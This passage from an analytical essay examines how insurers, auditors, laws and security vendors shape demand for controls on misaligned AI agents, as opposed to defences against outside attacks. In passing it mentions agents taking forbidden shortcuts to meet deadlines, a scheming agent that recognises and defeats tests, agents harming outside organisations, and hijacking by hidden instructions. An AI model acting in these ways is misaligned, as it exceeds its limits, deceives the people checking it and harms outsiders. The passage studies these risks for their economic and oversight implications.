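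Insurers disagree about how new the problem is. QBE told Reuters that it treats AI as "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk", and that its cyber policies still pay if AI leads to a conventional cyber incident. This should reassure policyholders more about hijacked agents than about agents that cause a loss without such an incident. Reuters found that some insurers may decide that cyber insurance doesn't cover an agent's costly decision if the agent was working as designed.

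Reports differ on how common AI exclusions are. Claims Journal reports that cyber insurers are mostly clarifying their wording instead of excluding AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, found insurers preparing to exclude it. Both may be right, because exclusions can spread in general liability policies while cyber policies still cover some AI losses. Recamara (2026), in *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers*, cites an industry report which found that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is still in policies never designed for autonomous systems.

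New policies are beginning to fill the gap. In November, Cowbell announced separate AI liability insurance for small and medium-sized US businesses whose agents act on their behalf (Insurance Journal, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026). It covers situations outside standard cyber and general liability policies (Rosanes, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, 2026). Liability insurance usually pays for harm to others, so it may help a supplier whom the invoice agent fails to pay more than it helps the company recover its own lost $40,000.

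A gap in insurance should increase demand for controls on misaligned agents, since an uninsured company bears the whole loss, but the company has to know about the gap. In Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026), the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally says that insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it, and that most companies don't know they have lost cover. Kenneally's company, DLTASKOP, plans to sell underwriters the evidence they need to price AI risks, so it would benefit if insurers and customers agreed with her.

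### What insurers and auditors could check

An insurer has to recognise good controls to reward them. Insurers have little claims data on losses from AI, and applicants for cyber insurance usually rate their own controls. RSA's survey suggests that those ratings could be misleading. Greg Nelson, RSA's chief executive, told Hinton that underwriters should ask for evidence instead.

Without evidence of how well agents are controlled, insurers face the used-car problem in reverse, because the buyer knows more than the seller. Akerlof used this problem to explain why older Americans struggled to buy medical insurance. As premiums rose, the healthiest people dropped out, leaving insurers with customers who cost more to cover. Companies that know their agents are poorly controlled may likewise be keen to insure them. An insurer could avoid this by inspecting agents before covering them, which would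 also give companies a reason to buy monitoring and tests.

Insurers already do something similar for physical products. According to Grigg, they own Underwriters' Laboratory, a US organisation that tests many mechanical and electrical goods. Grigg doubts that this would work for security, because attackers adapt to whatever the standard tests cover. Standard tests might work better for openly misaligned agents than for attackers, because an agent that takes forbidden shortcuts to meet deadlines isn't studying the insurer's test in order to defeat it. Grigg's objection would still apply to a scheming agent that recognised the test.

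Who pays the tester also matters. Anderson compares two systems for evaluating secure computers. Under the Orange Book, a US government standard, the government evaluated products that it would itself rely on. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor paid a commercial laboratory and so had an incentive to look for the one that would ask the fewest questions. Laboratories could in theory lose their licences, but Anderson found the results unsatisfactory in each of about half a dozen disputed cases.

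An audit of an AI agent could have the same weakness if the vendor chooses and pays the auditor, because the vendor might prefer one who tests prompt injection thoroughly and asks little about misalignment. Certification under AIUC-1, for example, would create more useful demand if insurers or customers chose which behaviour to test. Anderson adds that a certificate can harm users in a dispute, because a court may be less willing to make the vendor disclose how a certified product works.

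Laws could create demand more directly, but much would depend on their wording. If a law required protection against unauthorised access, companies would mostly buy defences against attack. If it made them pay for any harm their agents did, they would have a reason to guard against every cause of harm. A law that applied only to model developers would barely change the incentives of the invoice agent's owner, although it might produce test results to help the owner choose a model.

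### Rogue agents as a selling point

Fear of misaligned models can also sell products. PointGuard AI's advertised controls for rogue behaviour are one example.

If customers can't check whether a product detects misalignment, the vendor can easily claim that it does and has little reason to build a good detector. Such a market could produce many products that promise protection from rogue agents, most of which don't provide it.

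Hinton's article on Kenneally reports that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. This figure deserves similar caution as a reason to buy new security products, because an "AI incident" may be anything from a break-in to a chatbot's false statement, which nobody would expect a firewall to prevent. The figure also doesn't show how many of the incidents involved misaligned agents.

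Investors see some demand for protection from the risks of AI agents. Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco company, has launched with $10 million in funding to help businesses with the risks of deploying agents. One start-up's funding is little evidence of how the market divides its money between attacks and misalignment, because companies that sell protection from "agent risk" can mean either.

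### Motives and product scope

A manual lists what a product detects but not the vendor's reasons for leaving something out. Most claims about vendors' motives are therefore inferences from what their products cover.

| Explanation | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers can't judge quality | Companies' confidence is a poor guide to their incident records | Vendors neglect misalignment because customers wouldn't notice better protection |
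| Losses fall on outsiders | Agents in tests harmed organisations that had no part in them | Companies refuse to pay for controls that would prevent this |
| Vendors depend on developers | Vendors advise developers and connect to their products | Vendors avoid treating those developers' models as suspects |
| Developers are responsible for alignment | One version of a design paper left misalignment to safety researchers | Vendors leave it out for the same reason |
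| Fear sells products | Vendors advertise protection from rogue agents | Vendors know that they are claiming too much |

Vendors may also leave out misalignment for less commercial reasons. Security teams have spent decades on intruders, and formats such as MITRE ATLAS are designed for describing an attacker. An engineer used to working this way may leave out misalignment without considering whether a defense against it would sell. Internal product plans or records of lost sales would be better evidence of motive than a manual, but vendors seldom publish them.

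### Whether outside attacks are simply more common

Another plausible reason vendors concentrate on outside attacks is that customers experience more of them. Criminals can make money from attacks, and can send the same hidden instruction to thousands of agents for almost nothing. By contrast, Anthropic found only four serious incidents when it searched its own records.

A survey of 501 US technology and security leaders in September 2026 seems to support this explanation. In *AI Agents Are Getting Phished*, Hinton (2026) reports that 77% said an agent had acted on malicious, misleading or unauthorised content in the past year, including 57% who had a confirmed case. However, the email security company IRONSCALES commissioned the survey, and its first recommendation was the kind of product it sells. The definition is also broad enough to include an agent that follows an outdated price list,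 even though no one has attacked it.

RSA's survey used a different category. About 41% of its respondents said an AI agent had led to a security incident at their organisation. The cause could have been a hijacked agent, a mistake or a misaligned model, so we can't tell from the two percentages which cause is more common.

Incident counts also depend on what companies look for. A company with a prompt injection filter gets an alert whenever the filter finds an attack. If its agent pays the wrong account because the model is misaligned, an accountant may record the payment as an ordinary error. Attacks are probably still more common than misaligned behavior, but better detection of attacks makes the difference look larger than it is.

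A rare threat can justify as much spending as a common one if the loss is large enough. In another invented example, a company faces a 20% chance of losing $50,000 to an attacker and a 0.1% chance of losing $10 million to a misaligned agent. Both risks have an expected cost of $10,000. The company could estimate the first from its own records within a few years, but it might never see an example of the second, so that estimate would depend on tests and other companies' incidents.

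If vendors have mainly been responding to how often each threat occurs, more confirmed cases of misalignment should lead them to build and test better detectors. If the larger problem is that buyers can't tell how well the products work, more cases may mostly lead to more advertising until someone publishes tests that let buyers compare them.
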